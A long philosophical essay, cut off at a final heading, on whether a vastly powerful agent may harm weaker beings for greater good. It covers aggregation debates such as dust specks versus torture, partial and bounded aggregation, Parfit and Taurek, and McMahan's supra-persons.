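# How an agent of vastly greater power should weigh harm to weaker beings

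## What the question is and what makes power matter

The ethics of unequal power concerns what an agent may do to much weaker beings when harming some of them would do great good. The agent might be a god, a government or a superhuman mind, and it counts as powerful if its reach, knowledge or options vastly exceed those of the beings it affects. The literature is scattered. Theologians address the subject when they ask why a good God would permit suffering, and moral philosophers when they ask whether many small benefits can outweigh one person's death.

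The weaker beings are moral patients, meaning their interests count morally for their own sake. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and has duties. Most adult humans are both, while a rabbit is at most a patient.

### The storm and the valley

In a hypothetical case, an agent controls the weather over a continent. A storm is moving towards the cities, and the agent can divert it through a valley where one person lives. The diversion would kill that person, whom the agent cannot warn or move. In version A, the storm, if left alone, would leave 10 million people without electricity for an hour and do nothing worse. In version B, it would kill 2,000 people.

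The simplest way to decide is to add up. For each individual, multiply the size of the harm or benefit by its probability and by a number for how much that individual counts, then sum the results:

$$V=\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is individual $i$'s gain (negative for a loss) if the agent diverts the storm instead of leaving it alone, $p_i$ is the probability of that gain or loss, and $w_i$ is the individual's significance weight. If $V$ is positive, the agent should divert the storm.

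If every weight and probability is 1 and one death is one unit of harm, version B gives 2,000 − 1 = 1,999 in favor of diverting the storm. Even if the storm had only a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching the cities, the diversion would save two lives on average for the one it took. In version A, the answer depends on how bad an hour without electricity is. Ten million such hours outweigh the death if each is worse than one ten-millionth of a death. If the person in the valley has 40 years left, or about 350,000 hours, one ten-millionth of that is roughly two minutes. So if an hour in the dark is as bad as losing three minutes of life, which does not seem far-fetched, the agent should kill the person in the valley to keep the lights on. Many people who would accept the diversion in version B will balk at that.

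### Where the sum is open to dispute

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) consider a rule much like this one, which sums the expected harm to each individual. They call it "obvious", then show that it can lead to counterintuitive answers.

Philosophers disagree about whether harms to different people can be added together. In version A no single person loses ten million hours, and some philosophers conclude that there is no combined loss to weigh against the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a drawback of that conclusion, which is that if harms to different people never add up, five deaths are no worse than one. At the other extreme, in Karnofsky's *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, a dialogue with himself, the utilitarian side argues that enough days at the beach can outweigh one person's early death.

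Two acts can also cause the same expected harm but distribute it very differently. Suppose the agent could break the storm into squalls, so that each of 10 million people ran a one-in-ten-million risk of death. The expected toll is one death, as in the valley. Beckers and colleagues point out that people find it particularly troubling to single out one victim, and they consider adjusting the probabilities in the sum to match the way people overweight some small risks and ignore others. That may describe how people react, but it is less clear whether the reaction gives a powerful agent any reason to prefer the squalls.

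The agent also has to decide how much weight to give each being's harm. Classic utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, and they count similar benefits equally whoever receives them, so every weight is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* also describes prioritarians, who give more weight to people who are worse off. Others rank kinds of beings, so a god's or a rabbit's loss might count for more or less than a human's. Equal weights do not help much if nobody can put the harms on one scale. We can learn which of two outcomes a person minds more by asking what that person would choose, but such choices do not show whether Jones minds a blackout more than Smith does.

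Harm also depends on a starting point. Beckers and colleagues measure it as a shortfall from a default level of well-being, so the choice of default strongly affects what counts as harm. In their example, a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and save five patients with his organs. If the default is that everyone continues in their present state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms no one. For the storm, if the default is an ordinary evening with the lights on, leaving the storm alone harms 10 million people, but if the default is whatever the weather does by itself, leaving it alone harms nobody. The second default seems odd for an agent that controls the weather. Beckers and colleagues similarly object to a rival definition of harm that takes "no treatment" as the medical default, because it implies that doctors who treated nobody would harm nobody.

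### When a total does not settle what the agent may do

Suppose everyone agreed on the sum. It would still be an open question whether the agent may do whatever has the best total.

Consequentialists say yes, or something close to it, because they hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classic utilitarianism into about a dozen claims, including that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its parts and that an agent must bring about the best available outcome. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent. A philosopher can therefore rank the outcomes in both versions of the storm by adding up the values of their parts and still deny that the agent must, or even may, bring about the better one.

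Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. A constraint is a prohibition on harming that holds even when the harm would produce more good overall, though many deontologists let constraints give way once enough is at stake. The standard example is Transplant, in which a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones. Killing the patient would save a net four lives, yet nearly everyone condemns it. Some utilitarians answer that the surgeon should operate, and that our revulsion is a poor guide because moral intuitions evolved to fit normal situations. This answer is stronger when the agent is godlike, since running a continent's weather is far from a normal situation. But the conviction that 2,000 lives outweigh one is also an intuition, so the same argument casts doubt on it.

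Whether diverting the storm breaks a constraint depends on what the constraint forbids. Many deontologists rely here on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, that is, between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Philippa Foot's version of the distinction. On her account, someone does harm by starting or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to it, and allows harm by removing a barrier to that sequence or by failing to stop it when they could. Warren Quinn argued that the distinction matters because, if others could rightly kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would belong to the community and be yours only in name.

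By Foot's test, the agent that leaves the storm alone allows harm to the cities, and the agent that diverts it harms the person in the valley. This difference does not rule out diversion, because the storm is much more like Trolley than like Transplant. In Trolley, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do so. One explanation is that the bystander only redirects a threat that already exists. Another is that the surgeon uses the healthy patient's body to save the five, whereas the bystander would save them even if the side track were empty. On either explanation, the agent may divert the storm if the good at stake is large enough.

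The two explanations lead to different conclusions if the agent cannot turn the storm but can raise a second one over the valley, whose winds would break up the original storm. Under the first explanation, it counts against the agent that it would create the threat that kills. Under the second, the agent may still act, because it would make no use of the person in the valley.

Permission to redirect a threat doesn't abolish the distinction between doing and allowing harm either. Frances Kamm asks what the bystander should do with five people on each track, and answers that he must leave the trolley alone. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, he could choose either track. Likewise, if a storm is about to kill one person in a city and the only other path runs over one person in a valley, the agent must not divert it. In version B, then, part of the weight of the 2,000 lives goes to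 overcoming a standing reason against killing. In version A, the question is whether an hour of electricity can overcome that reason at all, however many people want it.

### Four things that power can mean

Nothing so far depends on the agent being powerful, and a bystander with a lever faces most of the same problems. A powerful agent can differ from the bystander in four ways: causal reach, range of alternatives, knowledge, and immunity from retaliation or correction. These advantages don't always occur together. A god would have all four, but a government can have enormous reach and still forecast poorly.

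Causal reach is how much of what happens to others depends on the agent's conduct. Ordinary people have nothing to do with most storms, whereas the weather agent allows every storm it does not stop. Jonathan Bennett thought it a muddle to liken "I could have prevented it, but I did not" to "I had nothing to do with it". Reach raises the question of whether doing harm remains worse than allowing it for an agent that could have prevented almost everything. Sunstein and Vermeule, in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that a sharp line between acts and omissions is misleading for government, which they call "a special kind of moral agent".

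Fiona Woollard defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. She argues that for people's bodies and belongings to be truly theirs, morality must forbid others to harm them and must also leave them free, at times, to allow harm to others. An agent that can stop a storm without sacrificing anything has little need of that freedom, but the person in the valley needs the protection as much as ever. If Woollard is right about the distinction's purpose, greater power would seem to weaken an agent's excuse for standing by without weakening the prohibition on killing.

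Power can matter by giving an agent more alternatives. The case stipulates that the agent can only divert the storm or leave it. That limit is plausible for a bystander at a switch, but an agent that runs a continent's weather could presumably weaken the storm or hold it offshore, so it may not really face the dilemma. Extra options may also make the same act worse. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who finds the cousin already drowning and lets him die, and judged them equally bad. Scott Hill adds a man who finds the boy drowning and could leave him to die, but kills him instead. Hill thinks this man is worse than either of the others.

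Bennett went further and drew the line between doing and allowing by counting the agent's options. Roughly, an agent is positively responsible for a harm if most of the ways it could have behaved would have avoided it. If an agent could set the weather in a thousand ways, and only leaving the storm alone would let it reach the cities, then leaving it alone would count as doing harm. A standard counterexample makes this hard to accept. Dust will settle and close a circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill, unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would save Bill, yet Henry seems only to allow the death by keeping still. Bennett himself did not think the number of options mattered morally. He thought it mattered how hard the harm was to avoid, which leaves an agent with many easy ways to avoid a harm little excuse for not doing so.

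An agent's knowledge affects the probabilities it uses when it adds up the consequences of an act. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes. Consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results have to say that she acted wrongly, if blamelessly. Those who judge by foreseeable results can say that she acted rightly. Both would say that an agent that foresaw the crash acted wrongly in buying the ticket. Most consequentialists use total consequences as the standard for whether an act is right, not as a method of deciding what to do, and they often tell people to avoid calculating because people miscalculate. An agent that seldom miscalculates might have less reason to keep to the ordinary rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry Sidgwick, a classic utilitarian, entertained the idea of an elite that calculates better than others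 and follows a utilitarian method in private.

Immunity means that the agent's victims cannot retaliate and that nobody can overrule the agent when it is wrong. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice, and that they could have no rights or property against us. His reason was that justice exists because it is useful to people who need one another's restraint, and the strong would gain nothing by restraining themselves toward such creatures. Immunity therefore raises the question of whether the duties of the strong depend on the weak being able to resist. It also raises the question of whether an agent that nobody can correct should act on its own forecast as readily as one that others can stop.

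### Power and moral status are different properties

Most writers on moral status assume that the agent's power does not change what it owes the person in the valley, as it would if Hume were right. A being's moral status determines how strongly it is protected against harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the reasons that moral status gives apply to "every moral agent (human, intelligent Martian, etc.)". Beings with full moral status have a very strong claim against being killed by anyone, even to save several others. The claim may give way when a very large number of lives is at stake, but the killing would still be regrettable.

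Hume's own examples make his view harder to accept. He observed that superiority over the peoples of the Americas had tempted Europeans to think of them as such helpless creatures, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Reading this, it is hard to conclude that conquest had reduced what the Europeans owed them.

Power is what an agent can do, which is different from moral status, or how others must treat a being. If a child gained the weather controls, the child's power would increase greatly, but neither the child's moral status nor that of the person in the valley would change. The claim that superior minds matter more morally is separate and needs its own argument.

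The wrongness of an act is also a poor measure of the victim's status. It might be worse for a parent to kill her own child than a stranger's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but the two children have the same status. If the weather agent had promised the person in the valley safety, killing that person would be worse than killing someone to whom it had promised nothing, but the person would still count the same as anyone in the cities.

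## Whether many small harms add up to a large one

In version A of the storm, the answer depends on whether ten million separate hours without electricity add up to something worse than one death. Philosophers call adding harms together in this way "aggregation", and they usually debate it using stranger cases than a blackout.

### Specks, shocks and headaches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, posed an extreme case in his October 2007 post *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. He asked readers whether they would rather torture one person for 50 years or put a speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people.

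The carets stand for the arrows in Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means raising to a power, two arrows mean doing so repeatedly, and three arrows mean repeating the two-arrow operation. Yudkowsky works the number out in *Pascal's Mugging*:

$$3\uparrow 3=27$$

$$3\uparrow\uparrow 3=3^{27}=7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$$

$$3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3=\underbrace{3^{3^{\cdot^{\cdot^{\cdot^{3}}}}}}_{7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987\ \text{threes}}$$

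A tower of exponents with only four threes, 3^(3^(3^3)), has about 3.6 trillion digits. A googol, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, has 101 digits.

Yudkowsky picks the torture. In a comment under a later post, *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, he explains that he had ruled out car crashes and other distant effects of the specks. He thinks the details hardly matter with a number this large, because if 3^^^3 people suffer anything noticeably bad, it will outweigh whatever happens to one person.

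In T. M. Scanlon's Transmitter Room case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they must free him now, however many people are watching. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) describes the theory behind this answer. When Scanlon asks which principles people could reasonably reject, he counts only concerns that bear directly on individuals. Each viewer can complain of missing 15 minutes of football, but the audience as a whole has no further complaint.

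Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006) quoted the passage during a World Cup. He could imagine some members of the Harvard philosophy department acting at once, but doubted that most people share the conviction.

Another much-discussed case weighs many headaches against one human life. According to Julius Schönherr, Alastair Norcross holds that enough headaches can outweigh a good human life, while Alex Voorhoeve, Dale Dorsey and Larry Temkin argue that they cannot. In *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, Li (2006) says that most people find Norcross's answer repugnant, and traces that answer to the utilitarian assumption that even trivial gains and losses add up across people.

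Yudkowsky's agent has to torture someone, whereas Scanlon's rescuers would only leave a man in pain. That difference matters to anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it, but it doesn't affect whether small harms add up.

### A hundred small steps

The best-known argument for choosing the torture uses a series of cases between a torture and a dust speck. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), presents the argument starting with one person being tortured. It seems worse to inflict a very slightly milder torture on 100,000 people. It seems worse still to make each of those tortures slightly milder again and multiply the number of victims by another 100,000, and the process can continue until the pain is no worse than a speck of dust.

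If getting there takes 100 steps, the number of people with specks is

$$(10^5)^{100}=10^{500}$$

This is vastly more people than could ever exist, but it is tiny compared with 3^^^3. If 100 steps seem too coarse, the argument can use many more, since it would take over 700 billion steps for the victims to outnumber even the tower of four threes. Another version of the argument starts with victims in water at 200 degrees. Each step lowers the temperature by a hundredth of a degree and multiplies the victims by 100. Cooling the water to 110 degrees takes 9,000 steps and 10<sup>18,000</sup> people.

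The argument's first premise, which Bentham's Bulldog calls Replacement, is that making a pain slightly milder while giving it to 100,000 times as many people makes things worse. The second is that "worse than" is transitive, so that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C. Anyone who accepts both must agree that some number of specks is worse than the torture.

Temkin and Stuart Rachels are the best-known philosophers to reject transitivity. They can accept that every step makes things worse and still deny that the specks at the end are worse than the torture at the start. But rejecting transitivity creates serious problems. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each trade and end up where they began, three cents poorer. Their judgments about combinations also conflict. A and B together should be better than B and C together, because A is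 better than B and B is better than C. But both pairs include B, and C is better than A, so the second pair should be better. Theron Pummer adds that giving up transitivity does not remove the oddity it was meant to remove, because there must still be some level of pain at which enough cases can outweigh the torture and a barely lower level at which no number can.

The alternative is to reject Replacement and say that at some point, a small drop in pain matters more than any increase in the number who suffer it. In Bentham's Bulldog's follow-up, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Avi Parrack points out that nature is full of such thresholds. If you warm a thimble of water by a tiny amount while adding 100,000 times as many molecules, you have more water. If you do this often enough, the water boils away and the thimble is empty. Bentham's Bulldog replies that boiling is a physical process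 triggered by temperature, whereas a moral threshold would simply attach enormous importance to a tiny difference.

Another commenter thought the threshold might be the point at which pain becomes unbearable. But what a person can bear may depend on trivial things, such as the color of the light in the room, and changing the lighting could then be worse than causing any number of slightly lesser agonies. Someone else suggested basing the threshold on nerve fibers, since a speck triggers different ones from those that carry pain. But a pinprick also triggers pain fibers, so this threshold is too low to stop the steps from running from torture down to pinpricks. Few people who reject torturing someone to prevent specks will accept it to prevent pinpricks.

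Someone who rejects Replacement need only hold that some number of tortures, perhaps a million, is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Philosophers call this weak inferiority, as opposed to strong inferiority, which holds that even one torture is worse than any number of the milder ones. Weak inferiority makes the break between the two kinds of torture much less abrupt. But it implies that whether a billion milder tortures are worse than one severe torture can depend on how many other people are being tortured elsewhere, even in another galaxy. Bentham's Bulldog finds that very hard to believe. It is odd, though perhaps no odder than a universe of specks outweighing 50 years of torture.

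### Taurek and Parfit on counting people

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek denied that the losses of different people have a morally significant sum. If we can save either one stranger or five others, he thought the larger number gives us no reason to save the five, and he suggested flipping a coin. He wrote that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine. C. S. Lewis had similarly argued that if two people each have a toothache of intensity $x$, you may call the total $2x$, but nobody feels pain of intensity $2x$.

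Derek Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that people who add up pains think fifty headaches might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are the same thing as one. A person can sensibly judge that having fifty headaches would be worse than having one migraine, meaning that the headaches would involve more suffering. If fifty people each have one headache, and the headaches are about as bad, there is about as much suffering as before. Parfit also asked why Lewis required only that a single person feel the sum, and not that they feel it at a single moment. Under that stricter requirement, a pain that lasted all year would be no worse than one that lasted a second.

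This seems a strong reply to anyone who finds the sum unintelligible, but Taurek may have meant that the pains of a million people are more pain than the pain of one, but morally no worse. Parfit could think of nobody except Lewis who believed that.

A more recent paper, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, develops a better argument from Taurek's later work. Sprinting ability does not add up across people the way weight does. There is no good answer to how many ordinary runners it takes to have more sprinting ability than Usain Bolt. Curiosity, cleverness and surprise don't add up across people either, and they depend in complicated ways on a person's point of view. How much it matters when something happens to a person also depends in complicated ways on that person's point of view, so perhaps it does not add up across people either. The weakness of this argument is that sprinting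 ability does not add up even within one life. Someone who runs 100 meters in 20 seconds every day for a year does not become faster than Bolt. Headaches do add up within one life, as Parfit says, which makes them look more like weight.

Parfit also suggests a defense for those who would spare one person agony rather than spare any number of people a minor pain. They can accept that the minor pains would be worse in total, but argue that the urgency of a person's claim to help does not always correspond to how bad an outcome is.

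Parfit has a counterexample to the view that the one person's claim is so urgent because that person would be the worst off. Suppose that each of the many was in agony yesterday, while the one had only a minor pain. Today we can spare either the one a day of agony or each of the many a day of minor pain. Anyone we don't help will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. Over the two days, then, the one would be no worse off if we helped the many than each of the many would be if we helped the one, yet some people would still want to help the one.

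Always favoring the worst off has another problem, which Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, illustrates with three people whose well-being is 20, 40 and 40. We can raise the first person's well-being by 0.1 or raise each of the others' by 100. Under a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst off, we must choose the 0.1 gain. Giving the worst off only extra weight avoids this result, but then small benefits to enough people can again outweigh a terrible loss to one.

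### Counting only the claims that are large enough

Many philosophers want the number of people affected to matter in some cases and not in others. Partial aggregation, which Voorhoeve developed in an influential form, is the view that smaller claims may be added up against a larger one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* gives two examples. A city choosing between two parks for a playground should build where more children will use it, because the children's interests are similar in size. But if a stagehand collapses just before the curtain rises, the theater must help at once, however large the audience is, because the delay to each person is too small to be relevant to the stagehand's claim.

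This fits most people's reactions to both cases, but it is hard to say where relevance ends. Hart defends a view of this kind in the thesis *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation*, but says it has been surprisingly difficult to explain in a principled way when we ought to aggregate.

Any fixed line also causes trouble of its own. Suppose that a claim is relevant to another if it is at least a tenth as large, and that a death counts as 1,000, a lost leg as 150 and a broken finger as 20. A leg is then relevant to a death, and a finger is relevant to a leg, but a finger is not relevant to a death. An agent that compares two outcomes at a time will reach these verdicts:

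| Choice | Smaller claims relevant? | What the agent prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 10 lost legs | Yes, 1,500 against 1,000 | The lost legs |
| 10 lost legs or 100 broken fingers | Yes, 2,000 against 1,500 | The broken fingers |
| 1 death or 100 broken fingers | No | The death |

If a storm could take three paths, this agent would steer it from the path where people lose fingers to the one where people lose legs, then to the one where someone dies, and then back to the first. A bystander at a switch seldom has three tracks and time to keep changing his mind, but a powerful agent may well have both. Defenders of partial aggregation can tell the agent to compare all three paths at once. But they then have to say which claims are relevant when there are more than two paths, and the choice between two paths may change when a third becomes available.

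*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* raises another difficulty for partial aggregation. Suppose a googol people, scattered over countless planets, each wait a few extra minutes for a show because a stage manager was chatting, and no choice about a stagehand is involved. If this matters enormously, our intuitions have missed it, and we should not trust them about the stagehand either. If it matters very little, then minor delays don't seem to add up even when there is no larger claim to make them irrelevant. The paper argues that partial aggregation loses its appeal either way. Parfit's distinction between urgency and badness suggests an answer. The delay could be a very bad outcome even though no one's claim to avoid it is at all urgent. But anyone who gives this answer accepts that trivial delays can add up to a catastrophe, and much of the appeal of partial aggregation was that they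 seemed not to.

### A ceiling on the total

Another compromise lets every speck count but makes each additional speck count for less. If the first has badness $b$ and each one after it is $r$ times as bad as the one before, with $r$ between 0 and 1, the badness of $n$ specks is

$$B(n)=b\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

The total never exceeds $b/(1-r)$, however large $n$ becomes. With $b=1$ and $r=0.5$, the specks count as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and together they count as less than 2. If the badness of each further speck shrinks more slowly, with $r=0.999999$, a million specks have a total badness of about 632,000, and no number of specks exceeds a million. If a torture is a billion times as bad as the first speck, no number of specks can outweigh it.

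Ibrahim Dagher defends a view of this kind, which he calls bounded aggregation. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* attributes a similar view to Lazar and Lee-Stronach. Dagher still gives the ordinary additive view a probability of about 40%.

Why should the badness of a speck in my eye depend on how many other people have one? The problem is worse if the same rule applies to torture. With $r$ at 0.999999, after about 21 million people had been tortured, torturing one more would be less bad than the first speck. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is about as implausible as a result can be. One reader replied that on a bounded view the later specks can be just as bad as the first, because the scale on which we measure total value might not be linear. That makes the view less dismissive of the latest victim, but an agent that ranks outcomes by the total will still hardly care about adding another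 victim.

Nojoumian also proposes an upper bound, but on the moral weight of a benefit to any one person. This prevents a single enormous gain to someone already well off from outweighing a terrible loss, though small gains to enough people could still outweigh it.

### A small risk for everyone

The argument that worries Dagher most is about risk. Suppose you are one of $N$ people, and you do not know which. If the agent chooses the specks, you will certainly get one, but if it chooses the torture, you have one chance in $N$ of being the victim. Elliott Thornley points out that when $N$ is large enough, everyone would be better off taking the chance, so the agent should choose the torture.

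If a speck has badness $s$ and the torture has badness $T$, someone who goes by expected badness will prefer a $1/N$ chance of torture to a certain speck whenever $T/N$ is less than $s$, which is also when $N$ specks are together worse than the torture. The veil of ignorance therefore gives the same answer as adding up the harms, without anyone having to believe in a sum of suffering that nobody feels.

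People do seem to accept such risks. Karnofsky notes that driving a few miles carries more than a one-in-100-million risk of death, and that anyone who enjoys the beach will happily drive that far to get there. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, uses similar risks to argue that common opinion is inconsistent. It seems wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save someone else's life, but not wrong to expose a person to a tiny risk of death while curing that person's headache. Yet if each cure carries a one-in-ten-million risk, we should expect about one death for every ten million headaches cured.

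Dagher replies by rejecting the gamble. He would rather have a slightly worse speck for certain than an ordinary speck plus an unimaginably small chance of torture. This is difficult to live by, because going out for ice cream or scratching your nose probably changes your chance of torture by more than that.

A better reply is to accept that the gamble is reasonable but deny that it shows what the agent may do. The driver takes the risk for her own day at the beach, and she can stay at home. Dougherty's patient takes it to get rid of his own headache. The person the agent tortures gets nothing in return, and if the agent knows who that person is, their chance of torture was never one in $N$. It would have been sensible for them to accept the bargain before knowing who would be tortured, but nobody made that bargain, and it is not obvious why they should be bound by it.

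Michael Huemer has a version of the argument that does not use a veil. Bentham's Bulldog retells it with Rayo's number, which is far too large to write down. Preventing everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe seems better than a one-in-Rayo's-number chance of preventing a torture. Suppose the same choice arises in Rayo's number of galaxies. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, it seems better across all of them together. But the alternative would then prevent about one torture, so preventing enough stubbed toes seems better than preventing one torture. A bounded aggregator can reject the step from each galaxy to all of them, because on that view what happens in other galaxies affects the comparison. The reply from the victim's side is weaker here, since nobody singles out a victim.

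### When small harms fall on the same people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a difference the victim could feel, but by the end the pain was severe. Later, each torturer instead pressed a button that turned the switch once on every machine. The victims suffered as much as before, but no torturer made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

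Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly. A change too small to notice can still make a pain worse, and even if it could not, the torturers together cause agony. The case gives a reason not to dismiss the specks by assuming that very small pains count for nothing. Parfit had allowed in *Innumerate Ethics* that the specks could be dismissed on this assumption, because no number of zeroes adds up to one. But the same assumption would mean that a thousand turns of the switch also count for nothing, even though together they cause agony.

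In Parfit's Harmless Torturers case, a thousand torturers each increase a victim's pain imperceptibly, and the victim feels the combined pain. It does not follow that enough dust specks, each in a different person's eye, would outweigh the torture of one person, because no one feels the specks' combined effect. Taurek, who rejected adding harms across people, could still condemn Parfit's torturers because the small harms add up within each victim.

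The puzzle disappears when one agent makes all the contributions. A single torturer who presses all thousand buttons has tortured a thousand people, and it would be absurd for him to defend each press separately. A powerful agent will often be in this position, because it can make by itself all the small decisions that many people would otherwise make, and it has to answer for their combined effect as well as for each one.

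This can also count against refusing to aggregate. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) discusses another case of Parfit's, in which an agent can spare one person a year of pain by giving a million others a minute of pain each. Someone who refuses to add up small harms will say that the agent should do this. Suppose a million and one people each face a year of pain, and the agent makes the same trade for each of them. Each person avoids the year but receives a minute of pain from every other person's rescue. A million minutes is about 694 days, so everyone ends up with nearly two years of pain instead of one.

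In the discussion, one participant wonders whether the value of each trade might depend on how many other trades the agent makes. The reply is that the value of sparing Bob a year of pain does not seem to depend on whether the agent also spares Jim. That seems right, but an agent that knows it will make every trade is choosing between one year of pain for each person if it refuses them all and two if it makes them all. It can refuse the whole series without adding up harm across people, because the series is worse for every one of them. If the minutes of pain always fell on new people, this reason would no longer apply, and the agent would again have to compare one person's year with other people's minutes.

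### Intuitions about very large numbers

Yudkowsky thinks it should not matter at all that most people recoil from choosing the torture, because people are very bad at responding to quantity. In studies he cites, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and would pay the same to save 50,000 lives as to save 5,000. Two Israeli psychologists found that people gave much more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the sum needed was the same. On this evidence, we should expect people to feel that 3^^^3 specks are no great harm, whether or not that is true.

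But the same doubt applies to the argument for the other side. In the version that multiplies the number of victims by 100,000 at each step, after two steps they outnumber everyone now alive. The sixtieth step compares 10<sup>295</sup> people with 10<sup>300</sup>. Someone who cannot picture a googol is no better able to see that this step makes things worse.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that we should trust a principle more than a verdict about one case. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, even a true principle that covers 100 cases will seem wrong in ten of them. This argument has some force, but the claim that no number of trivial harms outweighs a torture is also a principle, and it covers just as many cases. Our intuitions are probably poor evidence about 3^^^3 in either direction. But it is still difficult to give up either Replacement or transitivity, and that difficulty doesn't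 depend on anyone picturing large numbers. On balance, it favors the view that many small harms add up to a large one.

### The blackout again

With only ten million people, an agent can check its intuitions against what each person stands to gain or lose. Addition favors diverting the storm if an hour without electricity is worse than losing about two minutes of life. Partial aggregation forbids the diversion, since an hour without electricity is surely not relevant to a death. Under bounded aggregation, the answer depends on the ceiling. If the first hour is as bad as losing three minutes of life and $r$ is 0.999999, no number of blackouts can be as bad as losing 50,000 hours of life, and the person in the valley would lose 350,000. If the ceiling were ten times higher, blackouts across a large enough city would outweigh the death. Nobody seems to have a principled way of choosing between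 the two ceilings.

Suppose instead that ten million people had drawn lots for who would live in the valley. Each would have run a one-in-ten-million risk of death to avoid an hour's blackout. By Karnofsky's figure, that is roughly the risk of a 30-mile drive, and many people would probably accept it. But they did not draw lots, and the person in the valley gains nothing from keeping the cities' lights on.

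An agent that controls the weather will face such storms repeatedly. Over 10,000 of them, always sparing the valley would leave each person in the cities without electricity for nearly 14 months in total. Suppose each diverted storm killed a different person, picked at random from the same ten million. Always diverting the storms would then give everyone a one-in-1,000 risk of death. People could reasonably disagree about whether they would prefer that risk or the outages, and the agent could ask them. But if every death fell on the people of one valley, who never used the electricity, asking the people in the cities would not be enough.

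## Whether superior beings count for more

In both versions of the storm, everyone in the cities counted the same as the person in the valley. Suppose instead that the cities belong to beings whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed a chimpanzee's. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people think it permissible, and perhaps required, to kill an adult chimpanzee if its organs could save a human being. If our superior minds justify that, their superior minds might justify killing one of us to save one of them.

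A being can count for more in two ways. It can have a larger significance weight, meaning that an equal harm to it matters more, or it can have the same weight but more to gain and lose, so that harms to it are larger. Much of the disagreement about superior beings is about which of these explains why we put people before animals.

### McMahan's supra-persons

McMahan starts from the common belief that people are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one person for the greater benefit of others. He doubts that many people believe this literally, since most allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. A ban without exceptions would also make trivial differences enormously important. If torture is absolutely forbidden, then an act that only just counts as torture is wrong even to prevent a catastrophe, while a very slightly milder act may be permissible. McMahan therefore treats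 protection against sacrifice as a matter of degree, with most people giving animals very little of it and adult humans a great deal.

The usual explanation for why we have so much more moral protection than animals is our psychological capacities, such as self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons. Membership of the human species doesn't seem to be enough, since most people with secular moral views accept that a woman may end a pregnancy that has become a serious burden, even though the fetus is human. But if these capacities give us more protection than animals have, beings with much greater capacities might have even more. McMahan calls such beings "supra-persons", and other writers call them "post-persons".

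McMahan illustrates the idea by supposing everyone agrees that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it prevents the wrongful killing of about 1,000 others. He finds it plausible enough that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons could justify killing one of us, while killing a supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 of us.

These adjustments are small for such a large gap. Most people would kill a chimpanzee to save a single person and wouldn't require that 900 be saved. If supra-persons were as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, saving one supra-person would be reason enough to kill one of us. Anyone who finds it believable that we may kill one person to save 900 supra-persons, but appalling that we may do so to save one, already thinks the analogy with animals fails somewhere. McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

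Most people believe that human beings with radical cognitive limitations, whose capacities are no higher than those of some animals, have the same protection as everyone else. If such a large gap in capacities doesn't affect moral status, perhaps the gap between us and supra-persons doesn't either. But then it is hard to explain why we have a higher status than animals.

### Personhood as a threshold

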